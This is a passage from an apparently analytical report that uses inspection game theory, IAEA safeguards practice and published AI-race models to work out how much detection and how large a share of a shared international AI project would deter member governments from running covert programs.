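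| Visits in 12 periods | Member's expected gain if the penalty equals the gain | Expected gain if the penalty is five times the gain | Chance of a visit in the first period (penalty equal to the gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 22% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.003 | 41% |

With a severe penalty, one visit a year still hardly deters anyone, but six visits leave almost nothing to gain from a secret program. With six visits for twelve months, the inspector holds back slightly at the start, visiting in the first month 41% of the time rather than 50%, because an unused visit has some value as a threat.

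Leadership also helps here. If the inspector commits to the same probabilities, the member complies while any visits remain and cheats only once they have run out. Suppose that a caught breach is a quarter as bad for the inspector as a missed one, as in the two-by-two example. With six visits in twelve periods, commitment cuts the inspector's expected loss from 0.61 to 0.18. The remaining loss comes from the 18% chance that the wheel uses up the last visit too early.

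A treaty could remove that chance by fixing the rate of inspections instead of the number, an extension that von Stengel suggests. If the penalty equals the gain, deciding each month's inspection by a coin toss gives cheating an expected value of zero in every month, because the visits never run out. The average is still six visits a year, but the budget becomes uneven, since the coin might call for nine visits one year and three the next. Remote monitoring that the member can't observe would also remove the chance, though a member will always notice on-site inspections.

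Von Stengel also found that, even when the member may cheat several times, the inspector doesn't need to know whether it has already missed a breach. The inspector's best plan depends only on the periods and visits that remain and on the penalty relative to the gain. With three periods, one visit and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector visits in the first period with probability one quarter, whether the member plans one breach or two. The result holds only if the penalty for each breach is proportional to the gain it would have brought. For a covert AI program, the heaviest penalty would have to be for the last and most valuable step.

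The best timing depends on what happens after the offender is caught, however. Ferguson and Melolidakis analyse a variant in which the offender pays a fine and carries on. In their example, someone has twenty truckloads of toxic waste and can either dump each one in a river or pay to dispose of it legally. If legal disposal costs half as much as the fine, an inspector with one visit in twenty days should use it on the first day with probability one half. Saving the visit for later is worth less against an offender who will keep offending anyway. A shared project would be closer to von Stengel's game if it expelled members caught cheating, and closer to this variant if they only paid a penalty and stayed.

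### How soon is soon enough?

In Dresher's game, a breach either succeeds or fails. Avenhaus and Krieger also study inspectors who know they will eventually find any breach but want to find it early. Their example is spent nuclear fuel stored next to European power reactors. Inspectors check the whole inventory at the end of each year and may also visit at the end of any of the first three quarters.

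Suppose an inspector can make only one interim visit before the year-end inspection, and that inspections never miss a breach. If the visit always came at mid-year, an operator could start cheating just afterwards and go undetected for six months. The best plan is to visit after the first quarter with probability 1/3, after the second with probability 1/2 and after the third with probability 1/6. The average time to discovery is then 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, whether cheating starts at the beginning of the year, after three months or after six. No other plan guarantees a shorter average. The operator complies if the penalty exceeds what it would gain from five and a half months of undetected cheating.

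The plan limits a determined cheat to the shortest possible time, so it will deter the operator if any plan with one such visit can. The inspector can therefore use it without knowing how the operator weighs gains against penalties. With a larger penalty, many other plans also deter. For example, choosing among the three dates with equal probability works if the penalty is worth at least two quarters of cheating.

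Each store holds between 80 and 190 sealed casks, and each cask contains 19 fuel elements with about 8 kilograms of plutonium apiece. A thief would need to break only one seal. If there are 100 casks, an inspector who checks 84 seals has an 84% chance of finding the broken one. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that inspectors can keep the average time to discovery at six months by checking 84 seals on one interim visit, 50 on each of two visits, or 46 on each of three. The single visit requires the fewest checks in total, but at five minutes a seal it takes seven hours, and a one-day visit may leave only two or three hours for checking. Once travel and overnight stays are counted, more frequent visits could be cheaper.

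The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors use significant quantities to decide how much missing material they must be able to notice, and *conversion times* to decide how quickly they must notice it. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, one to three months if the plutonium was still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the process.

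*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that, on these assumptions, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. Longer times may be acceptable in a state where the IAEA has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material. The inspection goal for a plant therefore includes being able to conclude that the state hasn't diverted a significant quantity over the whole accounting period, which guards against gradual diversion. Inspectors must also check at intervals that the state hasn't diverted that much all at once.

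These goals are technical, and the IAEA set them on the premise that any state might have the means to make a weapon. The IAEA expects its inspections to deter, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Avenhaus and Krieger, who use game theory, instead call an inspection system effective only if the state's best choice is to comply, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. By their definition, a system could meet every technical goal and still be ineffective against a government that wanted a bomb badly enough.

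A shared AI project would need its own significant quantity and conversion time. The significant quantity might be the number of chips that could train a model above the treaty's limit within a year, and the conversion time would be the response window. This scheme fits stolen models less well. If one compromised device could be enough to extract a powerful model, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, the significant quantity of model weights is a single copy.

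### Dividing the effort among members

The deterrence formula gives each member its own threshold. Suppose there are three members, and a visit always finds a breach if there is one. The first would gain 40 from hidden cheating and lose 60 if caught, so the project must visit it with a probability of 40% each month. The second would gain 20 and lose 60, so its probability must be 25%. The third would gain 10 and lose 90, so its probability must be 10%. Deterring all three takes an average of 0.75 visits a month.

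If it divided the same 0.75 visits equally, each member would have a 25% chance of a visit each month. The most tempted member would cheat, and the least tempted would be inspected more than twice as often as needed to deter it. Deterring everyone with equal treatment would take 1.2 visits a month, 60% more. Inspections below a member's threshold are also largely wasted. A member that needs a 40% chance of inspection to be deterred will cheat at 30%, just as it would at 10%, although it is more likely to be caught. A project without enough visits to deter all its members would do better to deter some of them fully and rely on other means, such as intelligence or a heavier penalty, for the rest.

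Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, study this problem for the non-proliferation treaty as a game with many players. They seek a formal, quantified rule for dividing inspection effort among states, in keeping with the treaty's original emphasis on objectivity, and focus on the conditions for deterring illegal behaviour.

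To apply any such rule, someone would have to decide that one government is four times as tempted as another, and then defend that decision to both. The IAEA avoids this. When it tailors inspections to a state, it considers six factors, none of which is a judgement of the government's intentions. They include the state's nuclear industry, the type of agreement it has signed and its past cooperation with inspectors. Avenhaus and Krieger accept that a required detection probability can be used in place of a single state's payoffs, but this doesn't work for several states whose incentives differ. They quote the American statistician Carl Bennett, who said that IAEA administrators who tried it anyway were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

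This problem would be acute in a shared AI project because its members would differ so much. The United States has far more to gain from a covert program than New Zealand does, so inspecting both equally would be inefficient. Basing the inspection rate on the number of chips a member holds would direct most visits to where they are most needed, without accusing anyone.

*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that inspectors should spread their effort across states if each additional unit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, and concentrate on one state chosen at random if each adds more. Suppose a team can spend ten days a month inspecting two members. If five days at a member's sites give a 45% chance of finding a breach and ten days give 60%, splitting the time gives a 45% chance for each member, while sending the whole team to one at random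 gives only 30% for each. But if five days give only 15% and ten days still give 60%, the random choice is better, at 30% against 15%. Large data centres might well fit the second case, if inspectors need most of a week to understand how a site works. The paper also concludes that fixing the division of effort in advance can waste much of it, which counts against treaties that promise every member the same number of visits.

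### Declared sites and the search for hidden ones

A member can also choose where to cheat. The IAEA once focused on the material and plants that states had declared. After undeclared activities were discovered, especially in Iraq, it began a program in 1993 to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to a 1997 model agreement that gave inspectors more information and wider access. IAEA analysts now list the plausible *acquisition paths* by which a state could obtain bomb material. In one path, a state might divert declared spent fuel, secretly process it at a declared plant and finish the work at an undeclared site.

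*A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) treats these paths as the illegal strategies open to a state in an inspection game, and uses the game to judge how effective a set of verification measures would be. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, work at a finer scale, combining a game with a simulation of violations at a uranium enrichment plant to divide a limited budget within and between plants. Their players choose simultaneously, so the inspector doesn't have the advantage of committing to a strategy first.

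Inspectors have little information to help them decide where to look among places that a state hasn't declared. Canty and Avenhaus (1996), in *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities*, derive the best probability of inspecting each location from a subjective assessment of its importance. Without such an assessment, an inspector would have to treat a warehouse with a new power line like any other warehouse.

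The member will choose the most attractive route to a covert program, so the inspector has to make every route unattractive. Suppose a program built on diverted chips is worth 40 to the member, and one at an undeclared site is worth only 20 because building in secret is expensive. If the penalty for being caught is 60 either way, the inspector needs a 40% chance of detecting diversion and a 25% chance of detecting the undeclared site. A visit to the declared site finds a diversion 80% of the time, so a visit every other month is enough. A search for hidden sites has perhaps a 10% chance of success. Two searches a month would have only a 19% chance of finding the program, so the inspector needs three, which would have a 27% chance.

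The less tempting route therefore takes six times as many missions. If the project could run only two searches a month, the member would build the undeclared site, and extra visits to the declared one would not stop it.

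## How large a share keeps a member from racing in secret?

A project with weak inspections can partly make up for them by giving its members larger shares. The calculation below works out how large the shares must be. It is original to this report and uses invented numbers, so it doesn't estimate how tempted a real government would be to race in secret.

### The basic threshold

Let V be the value of the whole project and s the fraction of V that a member receives while in good standing. The share covers everything the project can withdraw from a member, such as profits and access to models. An honest member gets sV.

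A member that runs a covert program pays a cost k to build and hide it, whatever happens next. With probability p, the other members find the program while they can still respond. They expel the member, which loses its share, suffers a penalty F and falls back on X, the amount it can still earn outside the project. With probability 1 − p they don't find it in time, and the member keeps its share and gains G on top. On average, cheating is worth

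(1 − p)(sV + G) + p(X − F) − k.

Honesty pays at least as well if sV is no smaller than this. Subtracting (1 − p)sV from both sides leaves psV on the left, because a cheat loses its share only when the others find the program. Dividing by p and V then gives the sharing threshold:

s ≥ [G(1 − p)/p + X − F − k/p] / V.

Suppose V = 100, G = 40, X = 10, F = 5 and k = 2. At p = 0.5, the covert gain adds 40 percentage points to the required share, the fallback minus the penalty adds 5, and the cost of the program subtracts 4, so the member needs 41% of the project. At p = 0.8 it needs only 12.5%, and at p = 0.3 it needs 92%. At p = 0.2 the formula gives 155%, so no share is large enough.

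With these numbers, the threshold is 38/p − 35, in percent, so a given increase in p lowers it more when detection is weak. Raising p from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the threshold by 4 points, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers it by only 0.6.

This is the condition from the two-by-two inspection game, with d = G − k and b = sV − X + F + k. It therefore holds only under inspector leadership, because an inspector free to cut its visits would do so as the members' shares grew.

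Raising the penalty by 10 lowers the threshold by 10 points at any p. Raising the cost of a covert program by 10 lowers it by 20 points at p = 0.5 and by 33 points at p = 0.3, because a member that cheats always bears the cost but is penalized only if the others find the program. Tight control of chips, which raises that cost, may therefore deter cheating more than the threat of heavier punishment when detection is poor. Most of the deterrence in this example comes from the prospect of losing the share, so even if no member believed that the others would impose the penalty, the threshold at p = 0.5 would rise only from 41% to 46%.

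The fallback X is more of a problem. A member that makes chips or chip-making machines could still earn a lot after expulsion, and if X were 40 the threshold at p = 0.5 would be 71%. X also includes benefits that reach everyone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to AGI and gives the one that comes second a payoff too, because it can adopt the technology once the first has developed it. That makes losing an open race less bad. In a shared project, it would weaken deterrence because an expelled member would also get these benefits, so only benefits that the project can withhold count towards s.

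Wrongful expulsions raise the threshold too. If the project expels an honest member by mistake with probability α, the threshold becomes [(1 − p)G − k]/(p − α) + X − F, again in percent. At p = 0.5, a 5% chance of wrongful expulsion raises the threshold from 41% to 45%, and a 10% chance raises it to 50%.

A share large enough to deter a member from racing in secret may still be too small to persuade a state to join. Before signing, a state weighs membership, including the burden of inspections, against running its program openly outside the project. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, that burden limits how much monitoring a country will accept on entry, so faster detection can make cheating less attractive but also discourage countries from joining.

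### Shares cannot add up to more than the whole

Two equal members can have at most 50% each. With the numbers above, that is enough only if p is at least 38/85, or about 45%. Three equal members need p to be at least 56%, five need 69%, and nine need 82%. Generous shares can't make up for poor inspections in a project with many members, because the shares can't total more than 100%.

A chance of detection high enough to deter a member can still be too low to reliably stop one that cheats. If p is 45% and a government cheats anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the odds, it will succeed 55% of the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a numerical example in which a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout that would succeed 68% of the time.

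Equal shares are wasteful when some members are more tempted than others. Suppose a project has nine members of three kinds, with F = 5 and k = 2 for every member.

| Kind of member | Number | Covert gain (G) | Fallback (X) | Share each needs at p = 0.45 | Share each needs at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | 40 | 10 | 49% | 41% |
| Middle | 3 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 16% |
| Small | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
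| Total needed | 9 | | | 109% | 89% |

The project can deter all nine members if p is at least 47%. If it gave each member an equal share of one ninth, p would have to be at least 82%, because the large member would still be tempted to race in secret at any lower p.

On these numbers, the division of equity in MacAskill's plan seems to deter the largest member better than the others. The United States would get 52%, enough to deter a large member from racing in secret at any p above 44%. The other eight founders would get less than 2% each, and a middle member with 2% would be deterred only if p were at least 82%. Those countries would lose more than their equity, though, since expulsion would also cut them off from models and from trade in chips.

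Matching each member's share to its temptation to race in secret rewards governments for being dangerous. A state that expected to negotiate its share would have a reason to build up its national program before joining and to exaggerate what a secret program would be worth to it. Small members, which threaten nobody, would get nothing for keeping their promise and would probably refuse to sign. The project would have to set aside part of the total for them, leaving less to deter the others.

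Members that disagree about the future may be able to divide a project's benefits so that each expects more than a fixed split would give. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies how a machine should act for two people with different beliefs, and mentions treaties and joint ventures as other uses of its result. In its example, Alice and Bob are about to share a cake, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If they bet on the color, agreeing in advance that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob gets all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from splitting it.

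Two members of a shared project may both be deterred from racing in secret if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. At p = 0.4 each needs a 60% share, which is impossible with fixed shares. Suppose one is 90% sure that AGI will arrive before some date, and the other is 90% sure that it won't. A treaty could give 62.5% to whichever turns out to be right and 37.5% to the other. Each would then expect a share of 0.9 × 62.5% + 0.1 × 37.5% = 60%.

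When the bet is settled, the loser is left with a 37.5% share, which deters it from racing in secret only if p is above 52%. By then it also knows that AGI is close or that its own forecast was wrong. Such a bet could hold a project together for its first few years, but the project would need better inspections by the time the bet was settled.

### What does a covert program win?

A fixed gain of 40 gives odd results for large shares. A member that holds 92% of the project would end up with 132% of the whole project's value. That makes sense only if a secret lead brings something the project doesn't hand out, such as military superiority over the other members.

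If a lead brings only a bigger slice of the same markets and influence, a member that already has most of them has less to gain. Suppose a covert winner takes 40% of whatever the other members hold, so that G = 0.4(1 − s)V. The threshold is then

s ≥ [0.4(1 − p)V + p(X − F) − k] / (V[p + 0.4(1 − p)]).

| Detection probability | Fixed gain of 40 | Gain of 40% of what is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No share is enough | 60% |
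| 0.3 | 92% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 11% |

Sharing deters a member much more here, because each extra percentage point gives it more to lose and leaves less for it to take. With two equal members, p needs to be only 28%. The advantage nearly disappears in a large project, where each member's share is small and almost everything is left to take. With nine equal members, p needs to be 81%, about the same as before.

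If the winner of the race takes everything, the same calculation gives a threshold of 98 − 95p percent, because an undetected cheat ends up with V whatever its share was. A member's share has to be roughly as large as its chance of getting away with cheating. For two equal members, p must be at least slightly over 50%.

That result treats half the project as worth half of the whole. Governments may care more about being safe and prosperous than about having everything, in which case the first half is worth more than the second. If two members felt about the project as Alice and Bob feel about cake, half of it would be worth two thirds of the whole, and p = 33% would be enough to deter them even if the winner took everything. Aarne and Petrie's model uses the same ratio, with winning a race worth 1.5 times as much as an equal, cooperative outcome. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between two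 kinds of state. The figure would be between 2 and 10 for states that value territory and resources in proportion to the amount, and close to 1 for states that are content with what they have.

Much of the disagreement about sharing is over how large a share is needed to deter a secret program. No share is large enough for a government that wants dominance, because a shared project cannot give it power over the other members.

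### Sharing what the project knows

So far the covert gain has not depended on the know-how that a member takes home from the project. Let λ (lambda) be the amount that each point of a member's share adds to its covert gain, so that G = 40 + λsV. Honesty now pays if

sV[p − λ(1 − p)] ≥ 40(1 − p) + p(X − F) − k.

Each extra point of share adds one point to what the member loses with probability p, and λ points to what it wins with probability 1 − p. A larger share helps deter cheating only if p/(1 − p) is greater than λ, so with λ = 0.5, p must be above one third. Below that, a larger share makes cheating more attractive. At p = 0.25, for example, a member gains 31.75 points by cheating if it has 20% of the project, and 34.25 points if it has 40%.

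| Know-how carried over (λ) | Threshold at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 28% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 34% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 43% | 14% |
| 1 | No share is enough | 85% | 17% |

Leakage matters little when inspections are good, but when they are poor, even a little leakage can mean that no share is large enough to deter secret racing. At p = 0.3, the threshold is already 92%, and a λ of only 0.04 pushes it above 100%.

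Expulsion is also a weaker penalty for a member that keeps its know-how. If a caught member keeps methods worth a tenth of its former share, X rises along with the share. At p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, this raises the threshold from 82% to just over 100%.

Nobody has measured λ, and it would depend heavily on how the project was run. If the project published its training methods, a covert program would get them without having to develop them. If its researchers worked in isolation, little would leak, but members would have trouble checking what the project was doing and might trust it less. Some leakage seems unavoidable either way. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and they doubt that any AI project could secure itself completely against bribery, extortion and ideologically motivated staff.

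The arguments so far suggest giving members money and access while keeping the methods inside the project. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), gives a reason to share the methods instead. It models a technology race between a leader and a laggard. The leader would like to pay the laggard to drop out, but once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

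Sharing discoveries avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can work even when neither side can fully monitor the other. When the rewards for coming first are high, though, they work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

So the know-how that makes cheating more attractive for a member also protects it from being cheated. Money and access leave the member dependent on the project's goodwill, which might lead its government to start a secret program as insurance. A share made up of returns has a low λ, but the member may doubt that the returns will continue. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the dominant member will stop paying, its 50% share is worth only 35% to it, and deterring it requires p to be 54% instead of 45%.

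Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share only some of its discoveries. They cite as a precedent the non-proliferation treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. They think this bargain helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they note the worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology. An AI project could try to share medical models or safety techniques and withhold the methods for training frontier models. But frontier models are general-purpose, so peaceful AI know-how may be harder to separate from the dangerous kind than civilian nuclear technology is from weapons.

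In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the danger of helping a laggard catch up depends on how hostile the two sides are. A moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it could create a new danger. A very hostile laggard close behind the leader is more likely to cut corners, and bringing it level can reduce the risk for everyone.

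*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models several companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Three racing companies get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, and a common rule on how much computing power they put into research would stretch this to 69 months. In the limiting case of sharing, where every company publishes its findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear all of the extra risk that its own research created.

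A covert program breaks the condition that produces this result, because it reads everything the others publish and publishes nothing itself. Full openness among honest members therefore gives a cheat the highest possible λ. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals read what they publish. Openness could still help if the common frontier moved slowly and everyone could see it. A secret program would then have to do most of its advanced work alone, and it would get less of an advantage from the project than a leading company gets from its own private research.

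### When other members may cheat too

The thresholds above assume the other members are honest. If one of them might be cheating, an honest member's share is worth less. Suppose a successful covert program makes the honest members' shares worthless, because the winner can undercut the project's products and ignore its votes. In a two-member project, let c be the chance that the other member is cheating. That member succeeds undetected with probability c(1 − p), so the first member's threshold is the basic threshold divided by 1 − c(1 − p).

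At p = 0.5 the basic threshold is 41%. It rises to 50%, the most that two equal members can each have, when c is 36%. With the same shares and inspectors, both members stay honest if suspicion on each side is below 36%, and both cheat if it is above.

For two equal members, the values of p fall into three ranges. Below 45%, each does better to cheat even if it is sure the other is honest. Between 45% and 59%, the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. Above 59%, each does better to stay honest even if it is sure the other is cheating. (The 59% limit is probably a little too high, since two covert programs could hardly both gain the full 40.) Detection good enough to deter a member that trusts the other may therefore be too weak to deter one that suspects the other, so the project would need the higher figure to survive a rumour of cheating.

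Katzke and Futerman treat this kind of trust as central to AI politics. They ask whether the United States and China should race to build superintelligence, an AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly everything. The usual argument for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes this argument, on the grounds that people overestimate what the winner would gain and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

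Katzke and Futerman argue that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If q is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, for racing. Holding back is better if q is more than 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

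This figure is low because holding back together is worth much more than racing alone, 10 compared with 2. They attribute it instead to the wide gap between the two stable outcomes, 10 and 1. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, those two outcomes would be unchanged, but a state would need 50% confidence that its rival would hold back. For a covert program, the lone racer's payoff is in dispute.

In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, racing alone gives 2 and holding back gives 10, so the covert gain in the sharing threshold is negative. A government that accepted these payoffs would need hardly any share to stay honest. They give three reasons why it should accept them. A race could provoke a war, because rivals might attack a project that threatened to make their nuclear weapons useless. It could lead a state to build something it can't control. And whoever controlled a successful project might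 gain enough power to overturn democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman's own illustration shows how a government might see it differently. They imagine that the United States is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Either a loss of control or a Chinese superintelligence would be fatal, so a state that cares only about survival would accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build one, instead of 11%. Katzke and Futerman reply that the risks of war and tyranny come on top of the 10%. It is hard to predict whether a leader would add them, particularly if the program is secret and the leader expects nobody to notice it in time to start a war.

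Aarne and Petrie build the possibility of detection into a similar game. Two powers have an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth U(W), losing it is worth 0, and an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both sides with probability P(doom). If one side cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both race. P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheated first goes on to win. The agreement is stable if

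U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If winning is worth U(W) = 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe, P(doom), is 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only for a side with at least a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance near 50%, because the other side can start racing almost at once. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, while a higher P(doom) raises it. When P(doom) is high enough, no lead makes cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie's text gives this level of P(doom) as 1/U(W), but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when U(W) = 1.5. They consider it unrealistic anyway that no lead would be enough, since a cheat that was certain to win could slow down and take more care.

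A member caught cheating in this model suffers no penalty beyond having to race against an alerted rival, so the model is close to the sharing threshold with no F and a high X that depends on the size of the lead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer concessions to bring a leader into the agreement, making cooperation worth more than 1 to the leader. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning an open race, racing is worth 1.08 to it with the figures above, so a concession worth 8% would be enough. But the limit on total shares applies here too, and the laggard has to give up what the leader gains. If the leader's side of the agreement were worth 1.2 and the laggard's 0.8, the leader would stay honest up to an 89% chance of winning, and the laggard only up to 59%.

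Aarne and Petrie also treat defeat by a rival as being as bad as extinction by AI. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat, and Aarne and Petrie accept that allowing for this would make cheating somewhat more tempting.

The same pattern of two stable outcomes appears when rivals can watch and respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster grows as the leading company moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the companies pace themselves. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

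If companies can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them, restraint becomes harder to sustain. Longer delays make it harder still, since a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A shared project would probably be in this middle range for much of its life, with members that fear the technology enough to want a joint project but not enough to give up on a lead.

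### Sharing in published models of AI races

The closest published model of profit sharing is about companies. A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one to a race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, and the fastest one wins. "Enmity" measures how bad it is for a company to see a rival win, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

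When the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster is only 40%. If the winner must give half of the prize to good causes, and the companies mind this loss fairly little (0.2 on the same scale), a rival's victory hurts less. The leader is then more cautious, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 72%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, despite giving up half of the prize if it wins, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.47. A pledge of 65% would make the leader perfectly safe and raise its payoff to 0.87.

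Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. They also find that companies rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead, which helps answer the worry that a leader would break its promise.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes a variable that works like a share, though the states in its model make no agreement to share. Two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of the technology, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. The other main variable, C, is the cost of losing control, relative to the value of a safe win. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control.

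For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the model's formulas make pausing the better response to a pausing rival only when C is high enough. C must be at least 1.6 if the loser gets nothing, but only 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the prize. Pausing is the better response to a racing rival only when C is much higher, at least 8.9 if the loser gets nothing and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30%. Between the two thresholds in each case, both pausing together and racing together are stable, and Roussel and colleagues call this range the world of Trust.

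When one state is ahead, the one behind is harder to keep from racing. If the gap is modest and the loser gets nothing, the leader will match a pause if C is at least 0.4, but the laggard only if C is at least 2.8. The leader would probably win anyway, whereas the laggard has much more to gain from sprinting while its rival is paused. This is a reason not to give large shares only to the strongest members. A weaker member that is just capable enough to catch up could be the most tempted to run a covert program if the rest of the project has slowed down.

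| Model | What the players share | Can a player gain an advantage unseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Bova and colleagues | A pledged part of the winner's prize, which goes to good causes | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Nothing by agreement, but the loser keeps part of the prize | No, each side makes one choice and there are no inspections |
| Abraham and colleagues | Nothing by agreement, but the loser can adopt the technology | Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice |
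| Gan, open-source case | All research findings, at once | No |
| Stafford and Trager | Some of the leader's discoveries | Yes, in versions with imperfect monitoring |
| Aarne and Petrie | The benefits of a stable balance of power | Yes, until the other side finds out |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nothing | Yes, for a fixed time |

Stafford and Trager's model comes closest to a shared project with covert programs, but its players share knowledge, and the threat of an open race holds their bargain together. In the models where players divide the prize, nobody can cheat in secret. The sharing threshold combines a divided prize with secret cheating, but it is far cruder than any of these models because it assumes one decision, a fixed p and payoffs that everyone knows.

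A share that the project can take back deters cheating only through the chance of being caught. A windfall clause would also apply to a cheat that nobody caught, because it would make a secret victory worth less. If a covert winner had to hand half of its gain to the other members, G would fall from 40 to 20 and the threshold at p = 0.5 would fall from 41% to 21%. The clause would be hard to enforce, however. Bova and colleagues mention the worry that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and a state that had secretly won a race for superintelligence would be even harder to take to court.

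## How long must a secret program stay hidden?

A covert program only has to stay hidden until it is too late for the other members to do anything useful about it. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) gives three questions for judging whether a treaty is "effectively verifiable", and the last is whether remedies could come soon enough to reverse the damage from a violation. A 1989 US government paper on the START nuclear arms talks had already separated collecting information from judging whether a breach mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. The IAEA's conversion times apply the same idea to nuclear material.

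The response window is the time between the start of a covert program and the point at which finding it no longer helps. It closes before the program succeeds because the other members need time to act. If a covert program would succeed after 12 months and the others need two months to respond, the inspectors have ten months to find it.

### A pause between two rivals

The sharing threshold assumes a fixed chance of timely detection, p. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan works out how p depends on the length of the window. The model covers a mutual pause rather than a shared project. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, keep separate AI programs and promise to stop making their models more capable and to continue safety research. A member of a shared project would face a similar temptation, since it too would gain most from advancing secretly while the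 others kept their promise.

The leader first proposes a level of monitoring, m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make against a cheating country. If the follower refuses, both race openly. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance and then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one advances and the inspectors find out within the window, the other can resume its own program or keep waiting.

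The table shows what a country gets from each combination of choices.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| It advances | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (open race) |

Gan's payoffs assume that a country gains 1 from surviving and another 4 from sole control of the technology. It loses 0.8 by racing and 0.2 by pausing. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Two countries that both pause or both race expect to split control equally. The payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 for cooperation and 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for a breakout.

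A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If the inspectors do find out, the other country resumes its program and both get 1.0. Honesty pays at least as well if 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p is no more than 2.5, which means

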